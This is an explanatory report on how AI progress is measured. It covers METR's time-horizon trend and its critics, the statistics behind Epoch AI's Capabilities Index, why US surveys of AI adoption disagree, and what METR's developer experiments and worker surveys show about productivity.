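The doubling time is so stable because many of these errors multiply every model's horizon by about the same factor, which leaves the slope unchanged. METR's replies to its critics rely heavily on this point, and their author considers the slope of the long-run trend the most important result and any particular model's horizon much less important.

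An error that depends on task length can change the slope, but the effect is smaller for a trend that spans many doublings. METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two and the shortest not at all, with the error growing steadily in between, it would count about one doubling too many over that range. A measured doubling time of 7 months would then correspond to a true doubling time of about 7.6 months.

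Recent trends are more vulnerable to measurement error. There are fewer than four doublings between a horizon of 50 minutes and one of 12 hours, so one false doubling would greatly distort the trend. The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. In a comment on one critique of METR, the statistician Alexander Barry, who has worked with METR, wrote that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. He had also heard that, where METR had both an estimate and a measurement, the two were within a factor of 3 only about 60% of the time. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that a consistent error in the estimates for long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

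ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Because the newest models are the ones that solve these tasks, their measured horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than the estimate.

### Some tenfold gains are easier than others

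On METR's chart, a rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first step is much easier. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models while letting the data determine how difficulty increases with human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, it rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of human time, as METR's method assumes. Their version also better predicted success on results they had left out of the fit.

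GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, was near the start of this flat stretch. A small improvement in ability could therefore produce a large increase in horizon over the following two years, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. The flat stretch cannot explain the later growth, from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 within a year, because all of it was beyond the 30-minute mark. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

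A horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR measured. When its researchers applied the method to other fields, they found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance software job and models' success rates on it, although better-paid jobs should take longer. METR's author could not explain this.

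### Exponential or faster?

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post, fitted several growth curves to the data. Exponential growth, two kinds of faster growth and a curve that eventually levels off all fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month.

| Shape of growth | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
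|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law (accelerating in this fit) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

Each interval is calculated as if the shape in its row were right, so none includes the uncertainty about which shape to choose. The post also treats human times as exact, and it warns that this makes its intervals too narrow.

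Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the analysis had left out older models, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the longer record badly. When the post's author added the older data, the curves still fitted about equally well, although none captured a visible bend in 2024. The criticism therefore still applies to forecasts. It does not cast doubt on recent growth, because the exponential curve gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, almost the same as METR's own figure for the period since 2023.

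The post also claims that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving each of half the one-hour tasks and a 35% chance of solving each of the others. It will solve 65% of them on average, but its chance on a task of average difficulty (measured in log-odds) is 76%. Calculating the 80% horizon from tasks of average difficulty therefore makes it too long, and the post says METR did something like this.

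Kwa answered that METR's curve already includes the easy and hard tasks of each length. The figures for what he thought was Opus 4.5 support him: 110 minutes for typical tasks, 42 minutes in METR's analysis and 5 minutes for the post's preferred measure, which averages over all tasks. The post's author conceded that METR had not used the typical-task measure. Barry, who used the same definition as the post, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspects that the post mistook errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. If so, METR's figures may be too low rather than too high, but the question remains unresolved.

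Higher success rates are even harder to measure. The METR author estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% would require around 300 very different tasks of each length. Almost all the tasks would also have to be free of errors. If errors made 2% of them impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, and every model would appear to have a horizon of zero.

### METR's tasks run short

METR kept adding models to its original chart until May 2026, ending with Claude Mythos. On 20 November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

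According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. The new tasks reveal this weakness, which the old ones could not. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to deciding what research to do, but their scores depend on human opinion, and METR's researchers may be demanding judges of ideas in their own field.

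For the newest models, METR now relies on other evidence. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks (those whose results a program can check). It based that assessment mainly on a single optimisation task and on information Anthropic gave in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The conclusion may well be right, but it lacks the statistical basis of the earlier horizons.

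### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The ECI covers a longer period than any single benchmark can. A benchmark distinguishes between models only while their scores are well above the minimum and well below 100%, and new models soon score too close to 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes the statistical method behind the index, which links many benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. That study combined data from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

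The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. If the lowest possible score is zero, a simple S-shaped curve gives the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

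Suppose model A scores 60% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 90%. On a hard benchmark, B scores 20% and model C scores 50%. If both slopes are 1, B is 1.8 units above A, and C is 1.4 units above B. C is therefore 3.2 units above A, even though A and C were never scored on the same benchmark.

Errors pass through the same links. Suppose some of the easy benchmark's questions were in B's training data, and B would otherwise have scored only 80%. The true gap between A and C is then 2.4 units, so the leak has distorted a comparison between two models that did not benefit from it. The real index has many more links, so one wrong score distorts it less, but an error common to many benchmarks would not average out.

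The size of a unit and the position of zero have no meaning outside the statistical model. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. In the *Rosetta Stone* study, the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, compared with 14 points a year on the ECI's present scale. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with a score of 174 is not 3% more capable than one with 169. Epoch AI calls an ECI value an abstract number and translates it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

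The time horizon is easier to interpret because it uses human working time as its unit. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI gives up this advantage to combine many different benchmarks.

### The change to a Bayesian model

In November 2026, Epoch AI began calculating the ECI with a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and updates them together to fit the scores. This gives a probability for each possible combination of capabilities, so Epoch AI can calculate how likely one AI model is to be better than another. Barry, who now leads capabilities tracking at Epoch AI, also considers the new uncertainty estimates better justified (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026).

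According to Epoch AI, the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about 1 point on average, which is less than a month of progress at 14 points a year. The new probabilities are more informative than a ranking. GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

An interval of a few points can represent several months of progress. Epoch AI earlier gave o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, or about half a year of progress. Both intervals span far less time than the one for Opus 4.6 on METR's scale, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

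Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, 5 points above Astra. A line that starts at o1-mini's score in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year would have reached about 167 by then. Epoch AI also found that Fable 5.2 was above the earlier trend, but stressed that it was just one data point.

An index that fits an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores can't use a score of 100% directly, because the curve never quite reaches 100% and a perfect score would imply unlimited capability. Analysts therefore replace it with a slightly lower score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, counting it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while counting it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The choice matters most for the strongest models, which are the most likely to have perfect scores. Tim H (2026) raised this objection in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to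 how 100% scores are clipped*, within a week of the announcement.

Epoch AI acknowledges that describing a model's capability with one number is a simplification. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four numbers instead, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. By its estimates, models have passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. Using four numbers did not make the results more stable. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates at which models match various groups of people by a few months to years.

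### When the two indices agree

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both show that progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that ECI growth became 90% faster in April, and calls this consistent with a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October. The two results agree only loosely, because the dates are six months apart and one increase is more than twice the other.

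Even an exact match between the two indices would be weak confirmation of the acceleration, because they track many of the same models and depend heavily on tasks that a computer can grade. Developers can use such tasks directly in reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with growing use of this training method. If this training improved test performance more than it improved other work, both indices would overstate the broader acceleration in the same way. METR's author argues more generally that it is hard to build a benchmark that does not overestimate real-world performance, because any automatically graded task can also serve as training material.

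Agreement between two indices is even weaker evidence of their reliability when one is calculated from the other. Some commentators estimate new models' METR horizons from their ECI scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates at 80% success with figures for the companies' internal work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

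Gaps that large are good evidence against applying the converted horizons to everyday research. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. The conversion also adds errors, and the 80% horizon was already disputed by a factor of ten or more.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested the meaning of its index, the ECI, more directly by giving six models tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest ECI scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

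This result does not contradict the ECI as a measure of progress. A model can be far better than its predecessors and still fall short of what a job requires, and a pass mark does not measure how far short it fell. The work of one research organisation is also a narrow sample. But the test does undermine the common practice of treating a record score on the index as evidence that a model can do a professional's job. To find out whether models are getting closer to that, Epoch AI would have to give successive models the same tasks and have people judge the work by the same standard.

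## Why do surveys of AI adoption give such different answers?

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States around the end of 2025 were 18%, 41%, 47% and 78%, depending on the source. They differ mainly because some describe firms and others describe workers, and because the survey questions differ. These two causes don't explain the whole gap. Estimates also varied in mid-2024, from about 5% to 40% for adoption at work, according to a review of 16 surveys cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

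### Firms, workers and customers

Three of the four figures come from surveys that Allen compares in this note for the Federal Reserve. The other comes from the payment records of Ramp, a business-spending company.

| Source | What the percentage counts | Who supplies the data | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Someone at each firm | 18% |
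| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | Workers | 41% |
| Ramp AI Index | Businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI | Payment records | 47% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses AI | Senior executives | 78% |

The BTOS gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Since 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees and 95% have fewer than 50, its results mostly describe small businesses. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, weights each firm by its number of employees. It also draws 27% of its respondents from firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 2% for the BTOS.

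The 78% is therefore the share of workers whose firms have adopted AI, not the share who use it themselves. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees use AI, the company adds 1,000 to the Atlanta Fed's count but would add only 100 to a count of workers who use AI. The 78% also covers AI of every kind. When the Atlanta Fed asked only about large language models, the figure was 54%, not far above the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI.

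Even a single survey can give very different figures depending on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for work at all, 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it every day that week. Other surveys ask about the whole household. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 57% of adults in a June 2025 Census Bureau survey said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Compared with the BTOS, that question covers a period about four times as long and includes use outside work.

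### Weighting by firms or by employees

Suppose an economy has 100 firms. Ninety have 5 employees each, and 15% of these adopt AI. The other ten have 500 employees each, and 60% of these do. That makes 13.5 small adopters and 6 large ones, so 19.5% of firms adopt AI. The small firms employ 450 people in total and the large ones 5,000. Adopting firms employ 13.5 × 5 + 6 × 500 = 3,067.5 of these 5,450 people, or 56%.

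The share of firms that use AI and the share of employment in those firms can both be exact and still grow at very different rates. If adoption among the large firms rises from 60% to 70%, the share of firms rises by 1 point, to 20.5%, while the share of employment rises by 9 points, to 65%. If adoption among the small firms doubles instead, the share of firms rises to 33%, while the share of employment rises from 56% to 58%. One analyst could therefore report rapid growth and another almost none without either being wrong.

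The example also helps explain how 35% to 40% of workers could be using AI when only 5% to 7% of firms were, a gap that had puzzled researchers. One suggestion was that staff were using it without their employers' knowledge. In the imaginary economy, 41% of workers could use AI with their employers' knowledge even though fewer than one in five firms have adopted it.

Weighting explains less of the real gap than the example might suggest. Allen thinks differences in firm size and sampling probably account for a considerable share of the gap between the BTOS and the Atlanta Fed's survey. But weighting the BTOS by employment raises adoption only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap with the Atlanta Fed's 78%. The Census Bureau also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and firms with 41% of employment said yes. Even if the two groups of firms didn't overlap, together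 they would cover 73% of employment, which is still less than 78%.

The other 46 points must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Executives may know more about their company's use of AI than whoever fills in a government form, or they may be more eager to report it. Allen also suggests that BTOS respondents may still think only of substantial uses, because the survey was originally designed to measure those.

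### A natural experiment

Until November 2025, the BTOS asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. The Census Bureau interviewed respondents and found that the question confused many of them. Some thought it did not apply because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others said no, then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes these findings to support its own, higher figure.

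When the bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions", measured adoption rose to 17.3%. This comes close to a controlled experiment, because the sample, weighting and other methods stayed the same. A government shutdown had interrupted the survey for several weeks, so some of the increase could be real. But adoption under the old wording had risen by only 3.9 points in the previous year. At that pace, two months would add about 0.7 points, which leaves more than 6 points to the new wording. Real growth took until the following summer to add as much again.

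The two series cannot be joined by multiplying all the old figures by 1.7, because the effect of the new wording was too uneven. Allen finds that measured adoption rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. By Willison's averages, measured adoption among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. The bureau therefore started a new series. It could have measured the effect of the wording more exactly by asking half the firms the old question for a few more months. Ramp's economist reports that someone at the bureau opposed the change because it would break the record of growth since 2023.

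The old series ended just as some analysts thought it showed a slowdown. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which adoption among the largest companies was falling. Two months later, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that employment-weighted adoption had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy".

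Employment weighting makes such an estimate depend heavily on a few large firms. Each BTOS survey received about 20,000 responses in late 2025, about 440 of them from firms with at least 250 employees. With 12% of those firms saying yes, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points. Averaging several surveys narrows the interval, but a one-point dip could easily have been chance. Any slump did not last, since adoption among these firms reached 40.7% under the new wording by October 2026.

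### America and Europe

The wording of a survey question can reverse the comparison between the United States and Europe. Surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States, while surveys of firms had shown more in Europe. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this contradiction to the question in the American firm survey, which asked about using AI to produce goods or services.

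The main European survey, which covers 32 countries, lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks firms whether they use any of them and for what purposes. About 21% of the firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales and 31% in organising business processes. On average across countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production.

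In early 2025, about 7% of American firms said they used AI in producing goods or services, compared with about 4% in the European Union. Economists at the St. Louis Fed estimated that 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose, assuming that the two measures were related in the same way as in Europe. That would put the United States roughly level with the Netherlands, among the leading countries in Europe.

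The new BTOS question soon produced a figure of 17%, half of what the economists had predicted. Their method was further off than that, because American use in production had risen to 10% by then, and the method predicts 45% from that rate. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as the European survey does, makes little difference. The economists suspect that a list of eight technologies reminds firms of uses they overlook when answering a single general question. Two BTOS supplements with more detailed questions did find higher adoption.

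Another possible explanation is that many American firms never read the old question as narrowly as economists did. Of American firms, 10% said yes to the old question and 17% to the new one, a ratio of nearly 60%. The equivalent ratio in Europe was 21%. In the bureau's supplement on AI, production was one of the least common uses. A consultancy that used AI to write its reports, or even its advertisements, may have been answering yes to the old question. If so, the European ratio should not have been applied, and 34% was too high. The St. Louis Fed's broader point still holds, since the old American figures were much too low to compare with European ones, but the size of any remaining difference is unknown.

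### Errors in the answers

In the last four BTOS surveys of 2025, about 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share at 13.9% after the switch to "Super Intelligence" in October 2026, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

The bureau divides the number of firms that say they use AI by the number that answer the question, including those that answer "do not know". This in effect counts unsure firms as non-users. With 25.0% saying yes and 13.9% unsure, adoption is 29% among firms that gave a definite answer. If every unsure firm used AI, the true figure would be 39%. The bureau's figure can therefore understate growth in adoption when more firms answer "do not know".

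The new name seemed to have little effect on the headline figure, but the bureau changed the examples in the question at the same time. It replaced technical terms, such as machine learning and natural language processing, with everyday uses, including marketing, coding and customer service. The new name may have confused some firms while the new examples reminded others of AI they already used, and these effects could largely cancel out.

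Managers can also miss what their staff are doing. In the bureau's supplement, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. At least 5% of firms must therefore have reported AI use by staff but none by the firm itself. Respondents in those firms knew about the staff's use but didn't count it as the firm's. If a respondent didn't know about the staff's use, the firm would appear in neither figure, so the true gap may be wider.

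The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out that AI may be built into the software workers use. Workers who do not notice it will say that they do not use AI. This error probably grows as software companies add AI features to ordinary products. Surveys would then increasingly underestimate how many people use AI in some form, while still giving a reasonably accurate count of those who choose to use it.

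People may also give the answer that makes them look good. According to Allen, this bias has probably changed direction. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried about security, and employees had reason to keep quiet about using it. Now executives are under pressure to show that they are adopting AI. If a survey was 5 percentage points too low at first and is 5 points too high today, it shows 10 points of growth that never happened. Nobody has measured the size of this bias, but it would affect surveys of executives most. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) used such a survey and found that 69% of firms in four countries use AI.

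The BTOS is voluntary, and most firms don't answer it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a response rate of around 10% for the supplement, or about 117,000 businesses. The Census Bureau adjusts the results to give states, industries and firm sizes the right weight, but it cannot adjust for firms' interest in AI. Suppose 25% of firms use AI, and 12% of users respond compared with 9.3% of other firms. The overall response rate is then 10%, and the survey finds adoption of 30%. The published standard errors would not reflect this error, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

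Surveys that recruit people online can overstate AI use. People who sign up to answer questionnaires on a website may well use AI more than others of the same age and education, and weighting by age and education cannot correct for that. Some participants may even have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. If 5% of the responses came from chatbots that always reported using AI, a true rate of 38% would appear as 41%. A gradual increase in such responses would look like rising adoption.

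### Payments, logs and revenue

Payment records avoid errors of memory and wording because they show directly whether a firm paid an AI company. Ramp's economist used them to argue that the government was undercounting AI adoption, and the Census Bureau's own interviews partly support his argument. But the new BTOS wording closed only about a fifth of the gap between the survey and Ramp's data. Ramp's figure for December 2025, 46.6%, was about 37 percentage points above the last BTOS result under the old wording and 29 points above the BTOS result for that month.

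Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the kind of business that uses Ramp, which may not resemble the average American firm. Payment data also miss some AI use. Ramp says it probably undercounts businesses that get Google's Gemini at no extra charge with their office software, and FRED Blog adds that the index misses AI features in other products. The index can also overstate adoption, because it does not measure how much a firm uses AI and counts a firm with a single forgotten subscription as an adopter.

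Usage logs do measure that, but each developer can see only the logs for its own products. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 workers use one chatbot and 50 use another. Adding the two logs gives 110 users, but the true number could be anywhere from 60 to 100. Logs also record accounts instead of people, so someone with both a work and a private account may be counted twice. An automated program can generate a lot of activity without any new person starting to use AI.

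Revenue is an even less direct measure of adoption. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the figure was about $20 billion lower, largely because the higher one counted sales through partners in full. These partners sell access to OpenAI's models and keep part of the price. Whether to count the whole price or only OpenAI's share is an accounting question that doesn't affect the number of customers. The higher figure is about 40% above the lower one, so comparing an earlier total that counts only OpenAI's share with a later one that counts the whole price would show about 40% growth even if sales had not changed.

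Revenue can also grow without new adopters if existing customers spend more, and it can stay flat while use doubles if prices fall by half. It is good evidence that someone values AI enough to pay for it, but it doesn't show whether many firms use AI a little or a few use it a lot.

### Which comparisons are sound

The safest comparison uses one series with one wording. Under the "any of its business functions" wording, AI adoption in the BTOS rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Both figures are affected by firms that don't respond, managers who don't know whether their firm uses AI, and AI hidden in software, so the 7.3-point increase is free of much of the error these cause. Firms' own plans also give the increase some support. In November 2025 they expected adoption to rise by about 4 points over six months, and by mid-May it had risen by 3.3.

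Changes from one survey to the next are much weaker evidence of a trend. A simple calculation for 20,000 responses gives a margin of error of about ±0.6 percentage points, and weighting makes the true margin wider. Adoption dropped from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% two weeks later, and was back at 18.9% within a month. Each firm belongs to one of six groups that take turns responding, so averaging six consecutive surveys includes every group once and removes much of this noise.

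Survey results can also shift because the sample changes, even when the question stays the same. Measured growth in adoption doubled after mid-July 2026, from about half a percentage point a month to more than a point, just when the bureau was due for its yearly replacement of the whole sample. Adoption did not jump at the changeover, which suggests that the faster growth is real, but a few months of data from new firms are not enough to be sure.

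Comparisons between groups within one survey are usually sound if the differences are large. In May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14% in retail. Standard errors for sectors are about 1 to 3 points, far too small to explain that difference but large enough to hide growth. The Census Bureau found no significant change in the information sector between December and May, but the standard error there was 2 points, so adoption would have had to rise by about 5 points for the change to be significant.

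Subtracting one source's figure from another's is rarely justified. For example, 41% of workers use generative AI according to one survey, and 78% have employers that use AI according to another. The surveys define AI differently and question different people, so the 37-point difference can't be read as the share of workers who have access to AI but choose not to use it.

It makes more sense to compare the direction of the two series. Between December 2025 and September 2026, adoption rose by about 9 points in Ramp's data and about 6 in the BTOS. An error in survey answers would not affect Ramp's payment records, and a change in Ramp's customers would not affect the BTOS, so the agreement is good evidence that adoption really grew. It does not show how fast adoption grew, because Ramp's figure rose more in points, while the BTOS figure rose more relative to its starting value (34%, compared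 with 20% for Ramp).

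## How well do we know what AI does to productivity?

AI saves time on many tasks, but its effect on overall US productivity is still too small to measure reliably. Estimates of the total gain so far range from about 0.3% to 2%, and one official revision in 2026 raised measured productivity by about 1%.

An experiment can show that AI caused a change, but only for the people and tasks in it. National statistics cover nearly all paid work but can't separate AI's effect on output from the effects of everything else. Surveys reach a wide range of workers and firms, but respondents have to guess what they would have achieved without AI.

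### Timing developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known experiment in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

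Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided, task by task, whether they could use it. When they could, most of them used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and logged their own times. METR defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

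so a negative number means that AI saved time. The result was +19%. Developers took longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24%. Even after finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that is the difference between 119 minutes and 80. Outside experts were further off: economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

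Most earlier studies had found that AI made programmers faster. Two experiments measured speed-ups of 56% and 21%, but on artificial tasks. One task was to write a very basic web server, which resembles a lot of code in AI training data. Field studies found gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code or in the number of changes submitted, both of which can rise without programmers doing more useful work. METR avoided that problem by defining the tasks before randomly deciding whether programmers could use AI on each one.

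The slowdown does not apply to programmers in general. The 16 developers in METR's trial knew their projects extremely well, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer, and only 44% had used Cursor before. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) puts the average gain across many kinds of work at 17%. The trial's most useful result is probably the gap of about 40 percentage points between the measured effect of AI and the developers' own estimate of it, because so much other evidence depends on asking people.

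### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results but called them an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
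| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some social media posts presented the 18% as a measured productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley 2026) corrects this misreading. The figure comes from ten people, and its uncertainty interval includes zero. The larger group of new developers saved only 4%.

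The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to let chance decide whether they could use AI.

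Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks. AI halves the time on 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If she withholds half of the 40 from a trial, the trial includes 20 tasks that AI speeds up and 60 that it doesn't, and it measures a saving of 12.5%.

A year later, better AI cuts the time on those 40 tasks by three-quarters, raising the true saving to 30%. But she now dislikes doing them by hand so much that she withholds 30 of them from the experiment, and the measured saving falls to 10.7%. The experiment therefore makes AI look slightly worse than it did a year earlier. This error drifts because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it improves.

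Other faults were smaller. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't tell how long any one task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit, and that the developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before.

The first trial may have had the same bias. A participant's post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. If others did this too, the 19% slowdown was too pessimistic an estimate of AI's effect on their work as a whole.

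Nobody can recover the missing tasks from the data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data, starting from an overall speed-up of about 6% and reaching 20% with assumptions chosen to give a high figure, not a best guess. METR could stop people withholding tasks by assigning everyone the same ones, but the tasks would then be artificial, as they were in older experiments.

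### Faster is not always more valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR (2026) asked instead about the value of their work, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

People often use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which can explain much of this difference. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours a week on her usual work and one hour having AI build a chart tool that would have taken her ten hours. Without AI, the same output would have taken 49 hours, so she is about 1.2 times as fast. But if she would never have built the tool by hand, and it is worth no more than an hour of her usual work, the value of her week hasn't increased.

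Even the lower answers may be too high. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could check public results for two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. The sample was also unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and half of all respondents regularly used the coding tool Claude Code.

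### From hours saved to a national figure

A large time saving on one task can have a tiny effect on the economy. If programmers work 2% of all hours worked in the economy and spend 30% of their time writing code, then AI that cuts their coding time by 18% saves 5.4% of their working time, or about 0.1% of all hours worked.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming make a similar calculation for the whole American workforce. In November 2024 they asked people who had used generative AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), users saved 5.4% of their hours on average, or just over two hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who never used AI, the saving was 1.4%.

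The aggregate is a product of three numbers:

share of all hours saved = u × h × s

where u is the share of workers who use AI, h the share of their hours in which they use it, and s the hours saved per hour of use. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* has figures for the second quarter of 2026. In the previous week, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work. It assisted 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2%. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, h is 0.16 and s is 0.35, so each hour of use saves 21 minutes:

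0.392 × 0.16 × 0.35 = 0.022.

Any error in s changes the result by the same proportion. If people save half as much time as they think, the total time saved is 1.1% of hours. If they save twice as much, it is 4.4%. Surveying more people would not fix this, because the error in their answers is systematic.

An s of 0.35 means that people believe AI cuts the time on assisted work by 26%. If they overestimated the saving by 40 percentage points, as METR's first group of developers did, AI would actually make the work take 14% longer, and the 2.2% saving would become a loss of about 0.8%. Most workers are probably not that wrong, since few have spent five years working on a million lines of code, as those developers had. But no one has compared ordinary office workers' estimates with measured times on a national scale.

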